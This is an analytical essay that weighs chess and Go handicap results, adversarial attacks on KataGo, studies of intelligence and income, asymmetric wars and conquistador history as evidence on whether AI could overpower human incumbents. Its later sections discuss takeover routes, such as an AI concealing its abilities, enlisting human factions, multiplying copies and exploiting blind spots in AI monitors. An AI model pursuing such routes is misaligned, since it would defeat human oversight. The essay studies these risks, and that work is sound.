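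More calculation can make an ordinary engine worse at playing from behind. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and it most often revisits the moves that work best for the side making them. The longer it searches, the closer the simulated opponent comes to perfect play. Joshi's modification stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. The search then picks those replies at random in the proportions reached so far, so the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes while Leela's own moves continue to improve. Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent, with Leela starting without its queen.

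| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible imagined opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela's developers also had to retrain its neural network, which evaluates positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that the regular networks got worse quickly as more pieces were missing, and sometimes evaluated positions as if absent bishops were still on the board. New networks trained for odds games were much stronger. One of the first beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, two draws and two losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Komodo Dragon had the best earlier result by any engine at that handicap and speed, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

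The table shows Leela's results against individual grandmasters. The scores for Navara, Liang and Benjamin come from *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress). Those for Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Rapid games allow somewhat longer, and classical games can take hours.

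| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (before odds training) | David Navara, 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Rapid | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |

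A head start that was enough to beat one very strong engine could therefore be useless against another that had learned to play from behind. A player of titotal's strength would have little hope against the new engines in fast games, even with an extra queen. By December 2025, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela when it started without its queen.

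A large enough handicap can let a weak player beat a much stronger one. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. They beat the chess engine Leela on about the ninth attempt when it started without both bishops and both knights, by exchanging pieces and checking each of Leela's few remaining moves for danger. According to the analysis, online records probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse as a result.

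### Nearly perfect play, and an extra rook

Long games with prize money are a better test. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five.

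Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71% is about 155 rating points stronger than the opposition. The humans' average rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of about 2321 at rook odds. The true figure may be a little higher, because most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and young players are often better than their ratings.

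No human won with an accuracy below 97%, measured by how closely their moves matched a strong engine's judgement. Some players lost with 90–92%. They seldom made an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something, which usually made the game close, and then won as they made more small errors. The five humans who won found ways to simplify the position.

From these and other games, the Leela team estimated that in classical chess an international master rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. VnExpress gives Leela's rating in ordinary chess as more than 3600. At face value, the extra rook makes up for a gap of about 1,200 points. Without it, the human would score about one point in a thousand games.

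The team later tried a much larger handicap. In March 2026 it offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. It still scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the team gave the humans an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), players of roughly international master strength or higher then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, after a losing score on the first day. The runner-up lost 25 to 32.

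Leela often kept the position closed, so that its opponents couldn't break through without giving back material. When they won, they took more than 70 moves on average. In 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the bot's Lichess rating at about 2250 with the same handicap. In 2026 the team's estimate was about 2800. Some of the increase comes from comparing rapid games with blitz, in which Leela does better, but the handicap needed for a fair game has clearly grown, so a head start calculated to be safe from the 2024 results would soon have been too small.

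Draws were fairly easy to get in the challenge, since Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind. A draw did not earn the prize, but it might be good enough for incumbents in a struggle for control, who stay in charge if neither side wins. If draws count as successes for the humans, those in Jerusalem succeeded in 13 of 31 games rather than five, and Leela still won most of them. A stalemate protects the incumbents only until the challenger tries again, and the challenger might be stronger by then.

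### What time to think is worth

Leela's performance rating at rook odds was about 2909 in blitz, compared with 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Leela played fast in both, so the main difference was how long the humans could think. In a 40-move game, a player has a little over four minutes at the blitz speed of three minutes plus two seconds per move, and 110 minutes at the Jerusalem speed, about 25 times as long.

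The comparison is imperfect because the opponents differed. The blitz figure comes from 59 games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. Leela tends to perform better against stronger opponents. It is configured for an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it accepts early draws that weaker players are happy to take. Against only the better players in Jerusalem, rated 2150 or more, its performance was 2417, which reduces the difference from about 590 points to about 490.

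Even 490 points is a lot. The Leela team estimates that one point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points in odds games, so the extra time was worth about seven points of material, more than another rook. If the gain is spread evenly, each doubling of thinking time was worth about 100 rating points. Benjamin's result fits this pattern. At 60, and rated 2473, Benjamin narrowly beat Leela in classical games at the same handicap at which stronger players lost heavily in blitz.

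These games give some support to Grace's view that agents would have their largest advantage over people with tools in brief, rapid tasks. The incumbents' resources help them much more if they can slow a contest down. The rules of chess guarantee the slower player's time, but in most real conflicts either side can force the pace. The time controls in these games also favored the humans unusually strongly, because Leela did not use the extra hours. Joshi's results suggest that Leela's newer search would make good use of them.

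### Two stones against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo, the strongest Go program, and started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Shin won two of the three games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and that some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones.

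In the first game, which Shin lost, KataGo's second move was one that humans rarely play. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. In the second game, Shin chose a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. This left KataGo less room to create complications, much as exchanging pieces does in chess. Shin started only one big fight, and he said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* that he would not have risked it if he had been short of time.

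The handicap included time. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The match was also very short, at three games. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones, and that he said after the match he still could not be confident of doing so consistently.

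Shin also observed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. Leela became much better at odds chess when its developers made it prefer complicated positions to objectively best moves. Shin might need more than two stones against a Go program built the same way, so the match probably underestimates the head start a human needs.

### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. This is an exception to what Elo ratings imply. They put every player on a single scale, so a player who loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against a program that beats professionals.

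The program won by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo. A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The program lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

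One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used similar attacks to beat several other top programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after more training the attacking program won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at a superhuman setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's continued training on rings. As of May 2024, KataGo still lost 56% of games to a newly trained attacker,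 even with a large amount of search. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the resulting defender, beat it in 81% of games, but the defender lost only 4% when it searched eight times as much per move. The third was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

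Each defence made new attacks harder to develop, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. They did not find a defence that stopped newly trained attackers.

These results give the incumbents some hope that a system far better than people on average may still have weaknesses that people can exploit. Finding the first one took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, as well as unlimited practice against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. An AI company could practise against its own system in this way, but people facing a system that had escaped and kept changing probably could not. Such weaknesses could also hurt the incumbents, who may rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because an attacker could look for blind spots in the monitors.

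### What board games leave out

titotal admits that the experiment says very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with AI. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles against much larger armies. But the imbalance could also be enormous, especially if people discovered a hostile system while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might then defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. How far any of this carries over depends on several features of real conflicts that board games lack.

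Chess players can see every piece, but in a real conflict each side can hide things. Secrecy probably favours an AI system, which could conceal its abilities while people publish their laws and discuss their defences openly. People can keep some secrets too, such as which of the system's opportunities to misbehave are tests.

In chess, unlike in a real conflict, pieces never change sides. The incumbents start with nearly all the potential allies, so alliances favour them at first. But titotal counts defection and betrayal among the things that help the more intelligent side.

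An extra queen is decisive in chess only because the opponent cannot invent a stronger piece. Outside chess, invention favours the incumbents until the more capable side has the means to build things, and favours the more capable side after that. Leaving out invention weakens titotal's argument more than any other omission.

The rules of chess are fixed, whereas the incumbents can rewrite laws and disconnect machines. A chess player with comparable authority could remove more of Leela's pieces halfway through the game. This power strongly favours the incumbents as long as they can agree to act and their orders still take effect. A system that breaks into computers also ignores the rules, so the incumbents' advantage shrinks as more of their authority depends on software.

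Both players also know when a chess game has started. titotal began exchanging pieces at once, and Shin prepared for a month. People might not know that they were in a contest with an AI system until it had acquired most of what it needed, and a reader of titotal's essay objected that a superintelligence would not reveal itself at its weakest. Of all the things the games leave out, this one most clearly favours the AI system. titotal's argument applies when people catch a hostile system early, and we cannot learn from the games how often they would.

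A chess player who loses can play again. titotal needed about 50 games to win once at rook odds, and Xiong and Shin both recovered from early defeats. People who permanently lost control to an AI system would not get a second try, and the system might not get one if it failed. The side that can rehearse safely has an important advantage. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers who argue that this favours people for now, because testers can repeatedly attack their own safeguards, while an AI that fails once may be much worse off.

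## What past advantages in intelligence, technology and strength achieved

History includes the allies, inventions and surprises that board games leave out, and it has many contests in which one side was cleverer, better equipped or much bigger. But these contests were not controlled experiments, and the two sides usually differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference decided the outcome. The kind of advantage also varies between cases. Comparisons between species and between individuals concern intelligence, most studies of war concern resources, and the European conquests of the sixteenth century concern small groups with better technology.

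### Elephants, gnats and apes

Grace points out that more intelligent species do not generally rule less intelligent ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they do not govern gnats or have obviously more control over the environment. If intelligence reliably led to control, we would expect a ranking of animals by intelligence to look something like a ranking by power, but humans are the only clear case that fits.

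Elephants may have no reason to do anything about gnats, because the two hardly compete. People compete with other apes for forests, which people want for timber and farmland. Every species of great ape other than our own is now endangered, mostly because of people who had no particular wish to harm apes. Many pessimists expect something similar from AI, which might harm people by using things people need.

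But people have had much less success against mosquitoes, which still spread malaria and kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. Mosquitoes breed quickly and live almost everywhere, while apes breed slowly and live in a few forests. How a species fares against humans seems to depend at least as much on how fast it breeds and how widely it lives as on its intelligence. Like apes, people breed slowly, and we need land and energy that AI systems might also use.

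Human dominance also took a long time. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nobody farmed for roughly the first 96% of that time. Hunters probably helped to wipe out mammoths and other large animals, but humans did not yet dominate the planet 50,000 years ago. The delay fits Grace's view that human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge. We can infer little from it about how long an AI system would need, because the system would start with most of that knowledge.

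Others infer from apes that a small step beyond the human level might produce an enormous jump in ability, since human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar but humans can do vastly more. Grace doubts this because the differences between humans and other primates may include some that help with communication, which would be less relevant to AI. And if our ancestors did find one particularly powerful mental improvement, Grace sees no obvious reason why AI researchers would find the same one just as their systems pass the human level.

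The history of species is ambiguous evidence about whether a small, more capable newcomer would come to dominate. Only one species, humans, has done so, which shows that dominance is possible, but many moderately clever animals never became dominant.

### Intelligence, income and office

Comparisons between people offer more than one success to study. Grace estimates that an IQ of 130 brings a person $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which suggests a modest advantage. Grace adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. Writers, actors and comedians, who display their mental ability to an audience, become very rich or famous through it more often than scientists and engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should be rewarded at least as well as displaying it, though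 Grace allows that the difference may just reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few winners.

Military conscription has produced much better evidence, because some countries tested nearly every young man and can link the scores to later tax records. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used such records for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability and pay were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score roughly one man in six would exceed. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also did not explain differences in prestige among top occupations such as doctors, judges and members of parliament. One explanation is that luck and social background probably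 matter a great deal at the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

This plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, so it may not mean that intelligence stops mattering once people reach the elite. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in very similar Finnish data and did not find it. The Finnish and Swedish curves look much alike up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but above that the Finnish curve gets steeper.

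| Position in the Finnish earnings ranking | Average position in the ability ranking |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th percentile |
| 90th percentile | 68th percentile |
| Top percentile | 80th percentile |

Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. That band was designed to hold about 4% of people, though scores drifted upwards over the years, so the true share was somewhat higher. Terviö considered several explanations for the difference between the countries, including how each one separates wages from investment income and how hard future top earners tried on the test, but called the difference a mystery.

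A later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found almost the same pattern in Norway as in Finland. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), some high-scoring men had very low earnings, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners. So some minimum level of intelligence seems nearly necessary for very high pay, but far from sufficient. In Finland, about one tested man in five scored higher than the average for the top 1% of earners.

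Intelligence may matter more for invention than for pay. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues that linked the Finnish test scores to patents. About 7% of men with the highest score on the visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. This somewhat supports the idea that greater intelligence would bring power mainly through new technology. But most of the top scorers did not become inventors, and an inventor's employer often owns the patent.

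High pay is also a poor measure of power, since the best-paid 1% of Finnish men do not govern Finland as a group. Political office is a better measure. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, also used test scores from military enlistment to study Swedish municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, politicians scored higher than the people they represented for both intelligence and leadership. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for family background. Grace describes the curve for elected representatives as slightly shifted from everyone else's, rather than radically different.

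These studies tested only men, most of them about 18 years old, and PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* notes that training and traits such as conscientiousness also matter in demanding jobs. The bigger problem with applying the results to AI is that every man in these registers could own property, sign a contract and stand for election. The studies therefore measure what intelligence adds for people who already have legal standing, and a newcomer without that standing might gain less.

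### How often the bigger side loses a war

Most studies of war compare resources rather than intelligence, so they test the incumbents' advantage instead of the newcomer's. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998, using a standard dataset called the Correlates of War. A war counted as unequal if

(½ × strong side's soldiers × strong side's population) ÷ (weak side's soldiers × weak side's population) ≥ 5.

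Arreguín-Toft halved the strong side's total because powerful countries usually have other commitments. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars.

The formula multiplies a country's advantage in soldiers by its advantage in population, then halves the result. A country therefore needs only about 3.2 times as many of each to reach a ratio of five to one, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about ten. Some of the wars were far more lopsided. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, which gives a ratio of about 50.

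Arreguín-Toft distinguishes a *direct* approach, in which an army tries to defeat the enemy's armed forces, from an *indirect* approach, in which it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side, an indirect approach usually means guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side, it means attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. The main finding is that the stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

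The Vietnam War shows that a side able to dominate may not do so. American forces won nearly all the large battles against North Vietnamese regular units. North Vietnam's leaders studied these defeats and moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war in the South, where American firepower killed many civilians and slowly turned the contest in the guerrillas' favour. Choosing where to fight helped the weaker side more than fighting slightly better would have.

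If strategy alone can raise the weaker side's chance of winning from 24% to 63%, a newcomer that excelled at strategy might not need many resources. But Arreguín-Toft warns that the data show only a correlation and that information is missing for many colonial and civil wars. Armies also can't switch approaches freely, because their equipment and training suit one way of fighting. An AI system might switch faster, but people might also adapt faster once they saw what it was doing.

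Weaker sides have also won increasingly often. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the percentages for each half-century, and the original article gives the share of wars in which the sides used opposite approaches. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how often the weaker side would have won if its chances had stayed at 24% when both sides used the same approach and 63% when they used opposite ones.

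| Period | Weaker side won | Opposite approaches | Expected wins from approaches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% | 6% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% | 10% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% | 16% | 30% |
| 1950 to late 1990s | 51% | 22% | 33% |

The change in approaches would have raised the weaker side's success rate by only about seven percentage points, but it rose by 39. Something else must have made large armies less effective. Arreguín-Toft discusses two possible causes, the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism, which made people more willing to die for independence. Under either explanation, an advantage's value depends heavily on the period, so a success rate from the nineteenth century may be a poor guide to the twenty-first.

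### What winning meant in these wars

The weaker side's victories are less impressive than they first appear. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. North Vietnam won because the United States withdrew, and it never came close to governing the United States. Most of the weaker sides were defending their own territory and could win by holding out until the invader gave up.

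The political scientist Andrew Mack explained such outcomes by what each side had at stake. He argued that a weak country fights for its survival and a powerful one does not, so the powerful country's public eventually forces it to stop. Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful countries often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, but agrees that a long war makes them politically vulnerable.

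Little in this explanation would help an AI system trying to take over the world. People could not withdraw from such a war and would have strong reason to keep fighting once they understood the stakes. The system would do better if they thought of it as a distant nuisance, or if each government believed the problem was somebody else's.

Suppose instead that an AI system had already taken control and people were the guerrillas. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, a population that will feed and inform them, and some restraint from their enemy. In the Murid War, which began in 1830, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus ambushed Russian columns from the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds, and resistance collapsed by 1859. A hostile system that had no use for people would have even less reason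 for restraint. The high success rate of weaker sides since 1950 is therefore poor evidence that people could win back control after losing it.

Lists of wars are also a biased sample, because small countries that expect certain defeat often give in without fighting. The countries that do fight are more likely to have good terrain, determined fighters or a powerful ally. So a 30% success rate among weaker sides that fought does not mean that a randomly chosen weak party has a 30% chance against a strong one.

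The same bias affects research on smaller disputes. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio, the usual measure of one country's military power relative to another's. It was barely better than random guessing at predicting who would prevail in militarised disputes, which include threats and clashes short of war. That may be partly because governments avoid disputes they are obviously going to lose, so the data don't include the disputes that a country's power deterred.

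Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same information in more complicated ways. The new measure predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the old one. So resources do help predict who will win, but a simple ratio loses most of that information. Saying that humanity has a thousand times the resources of a rogue AI would have the same weakness.

### Three small forces that took over large societies

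In these wars the weaker side mostly had to avoid being conquered. The best historical evidence that a small newcomer could take over comes from cases in which a tiny force conquered a much larger society. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* collects three of them.

| Leader | Size of the force | What it captured | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
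| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 soldiers at first | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital | Tens of thousands of local allies, Spanish reinforcements, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, 1532–1533 | 168 men when he seized the Inca ruler | Cusco, the Inca capital | An Inca civil war, local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1507–1515 | Seldom more than about 2,000 men | The ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz | Strong ships and cannon, local allies |

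Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even though it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about the region at first and quarrels internally. The European conquerors he studied had better technology and more useful experience than their opponents, but their advantage was not overwhelming, since this was before the Industrial Revolution and guns were slow and unreliable. A moderate capability advantage might therefore be enough for an AI system to dominate.

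Historians generally give the conquerors less of the credit for the Spanish conquests. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses disease, divisions among the local peoples and the many who fought on the Spanish side. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were old enemies of the Aztecs and supplied far more soldiers than Cortés did. Cortés was driven from Tenochtitlan in 1520 with heavy losses and could hardly have returned without the Tlaxcalans. Smallpox then killed a great many of the city's defenders, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire as a civil war was ending, and captured an emperor whom half the country had just been fighting.

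Disease cannot explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But he also conquered less, seizing ports from which Portuguese ships could control and tax trade and leaving the large inland states alone. His case suggests that a newcomer with an advantage in one area can take valuable positions in that area, but it is weaker evidence that the newcomer could then take everything else.

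The role of local allies is ambiguous. If the Tlaxcalans did most of the fighting, the conquest of the Aztec Empire looks much less like a takeover by 500 Spaniards. But the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. A newcomer that can persuade existing factions to do most of its fighting needs very little strength of its own. A hostile AI system might offer a similar alliance to a government or company that wanted to defeat a rival.

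Cortés also had reinforcements, which such a system might lack. More Spaniards kept arriving, many of them attracted by news of his success, while disease reduced the local population. If his 500 men had been the only Europeans who ever came, their local allies could have turned on them after the victory. An AI system's nearest equivalent to reinforcements is more copies of itself, which its human allies could prevent as long as they controlled the hardware.

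These conquests also involved no difference in intelligence. Spaniards and Aztecs had the same kind of brain, so Cortés succeeded because of his technology, his experience and the political situation he found. This makes the comparison more alarming for people worried about AI, since a newcomer might not need to be smarter to win, but it also means the conquests don't directly support the argument that greater intelligence leads to power.

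### The expeditions that failed

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, but other Spaniards with roughly the same technology as Cortés failed. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba led about a hundred men to the Yucatán, where Maya warriors killed roughly half of them, and he died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico City. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States and died there in 1542 without conquering anything. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their territory until the nineteenth century.

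Even the winners often failed. Pizarro turned back from his first attempt to reach Peru, and Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 but did not capture it.

We cannot work out how often such attempts succeed from three famous successes without knowing how many people tried. If there were 30 comparable expeditions, the success rate was 10%, but if there were 300, it was 1%. There is no agreed list, partly because it is unclear what counts as comparable. Some expeditions, for example, were looking for gold or slaves rather than an empire.

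Kokotajlo's modest conclusion, that takeover is possible, survives this objection because one success is enough to show it. But the objection is a serious one to the claim that takeover is likely. The failures suggest that the same advantage can lead to an empire or, as in Florida, to death, depending on whether the newcomers find a centralised state they can seize from the top and enemies of that state who want their help. The modern world has plenty of rivalries to exploit, but no single ruler whose capture would paralyse all of it.

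A low success rate is reassuring only if there are few attempts. If a hundred systems made independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from the early ones. When Pizarro captured their ruler, the Incas apparently knew nothing of the conquest of Mexico eleven years earlier. A government today would hear about a failed AI takeover within hours, but it might not respond sensibly.

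Selection can also bias the record in the other direction, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that destroyed humanity. We should therefore expect to find no such disasters in the record, whether they are rare or common. Grace thinks a superhuman AI is unlikely, on the face of it, to rapidly destroy the world, because no other entity has ever done so. That is a reasonable starting point, but this selection effect weakens it. The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence, since people would have survived to describe them.

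### Are the differences between people too small to matter?

The main objection to all this evidence is that differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence. If so, we cannot use the Finnish tax records to predict the effects of a much larger difference, just as we cannot learn what it would be like to be as tall as a building by studying people between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall.

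Grace replies that the human range is wide, at least for some skills. In chess, the best players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst. According to guesses Grace found online, amateurs are 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random, so the human range may be larger than the gap between random and amateur play. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from reaching amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

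Stockfish's lead of about 700 points over the best human is only a third of that range. Chess may be unusual, though, because even a perfect player can only win or draw, and nobody knows the limit of skill at inventing weapons or managing a conspiracy.

Grace's reply also has a gap, because much of the range in chess skill comes from practice, and the worst players have mostly never studied the game. Two people can be thousands of rating points apart even if their brains are almost equally capable. So a wide range of skill does not show that people differ widely in the general ability to plan and invent, which is the ability at issue in the argument about superintelligence. But the reply does undermine the claim that people are nearly identical in the skills they actually have, and a contest depends on those skills.

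Some invented figures show how little we can learn by extending the human data upwards. Suppose that people with an IQ of 100 earn $50,000 a year and people with an IQ of 130 earn $60,000, which is within Grace's range. If every further 30 points added another $10,000, someone with an IQ of 160 would earn $70,000. If every 30 points instead raised pay by 20%, the same person would earn $72,000. Researchers would struggle to tell these two rules apart, because so few people score that high. But at an IQ of 1,000, the first rule gives $350,000 a year and the second gives about $12 million. (An IQ of 1,000 has no real meaning, since the scale only ranks people against each other.)

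Neither figure would be enough to control the world, but they aren't a good reason for confidence, because both rules assume that more intelligence keeps bringing more of the same thing. Someone much more intelligent than anyone alive might be able to do something that no amount of ordinary intelligence could, such as solve a mathematical problem too hard for everybody else, which is Grace's example.

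This evidence is most relevant to systems near the human level, and less relevant the further a system exceeds it. A system only somewhat smarter than the best people would fall just outside the range of the Finnish and Swedish data. At the top of that range, greater intelligence brings a real but moderate advantage, and money, luck and other people's cooperation still matter a great deal. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that such a system would gain control through intelligence alone.

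Studies of individual people leave out the advantages that even a roughly human-level AI system could get from speed and copying. A hundred thousand fast copies of a moderately clever worker would have more in common with an army or a nation than with one very intelligent person. The historical record for groups is mixed, including both Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire and the failed Narváez expedition, whose landing party in Florida was eventually reduced to four men.

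## Whether slow institutions hand decisions to faster systems

AI systems may never need to fight for control the way Cortés fought for Tenochtitlan, because companies, governments and individuals have their own reasons to give them work. The important questions are then how much these people and institutions hand over and whether they could get it back.

A shop owner who asks an AI agent to compare ten suppliers, but makes the choice personally, has *delegated a task*. If the agent picks the supplier and places the order, the owner has *delegated a decision*, but can still overrule the agent next month. The owner has *lost the ability to take the decision back* once nobody in the shop knows the suppliers, only the agent can make sense of the records, and a week without the agent would ruin the business. The owner has the same legal rights in all three cases.

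### The argument from inferiority

In 2024 Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote up two arguments that people could lose control without a fight. One of them, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, has five steps (AI Impacts is Grace's research group):

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
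3. AI systems will often be able to make other decisions too, because their skill will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

A system can count as superior here by being cheaper or faster, as well as by thinking better. A firm might replace its purchasing staff with a system that costs a hundredth as much but chooses slightly worse suppliers. People could therefore hand over many decisions well before AI has better judgement than they do.

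The prediction that people will hand over most decisions is plausible but not certain, given Grace's point about employers' distrust. The manipulation step requires AI systems to have aims of their own, but the argument holds without that step.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that systems making most decisions would control the future. Control depends on the few decisions that set the purpose of all the others, and on who can overrule whom. A car's computer decides when to inject fuel thousands of times a minute, but the driver controls the car because the driver decides where it goes. AI systems could make 99% of the world's decisions without threatening anyone if people kept the decisions that set the purpose of the rest and the power to overrule the systems.

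People might keep formal authority over those decisions but be unable to make them well. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra's comparison to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult allies, and a dishonest candidate can do just as well as an honest one in interviews and work trials. The child can dismiss anyone but doesn't know whom to dismiss. People would be better off than the child if AI systems they had already tested helped them choose, unless those systems sided with the candidates.

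### The argument from speed

The companion argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, does not require AI to be better than people at anything except going fast:

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People have less control over faster changes, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
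3. Events could become so fast that people have a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad for them.

The speed could come from AI systems acting faster than the workers they replace, but also from unusually quick progress in AI, weapons or society. Rapid social change could overwhelm a legislature even if no individual AI system worked faster than a civil servant.

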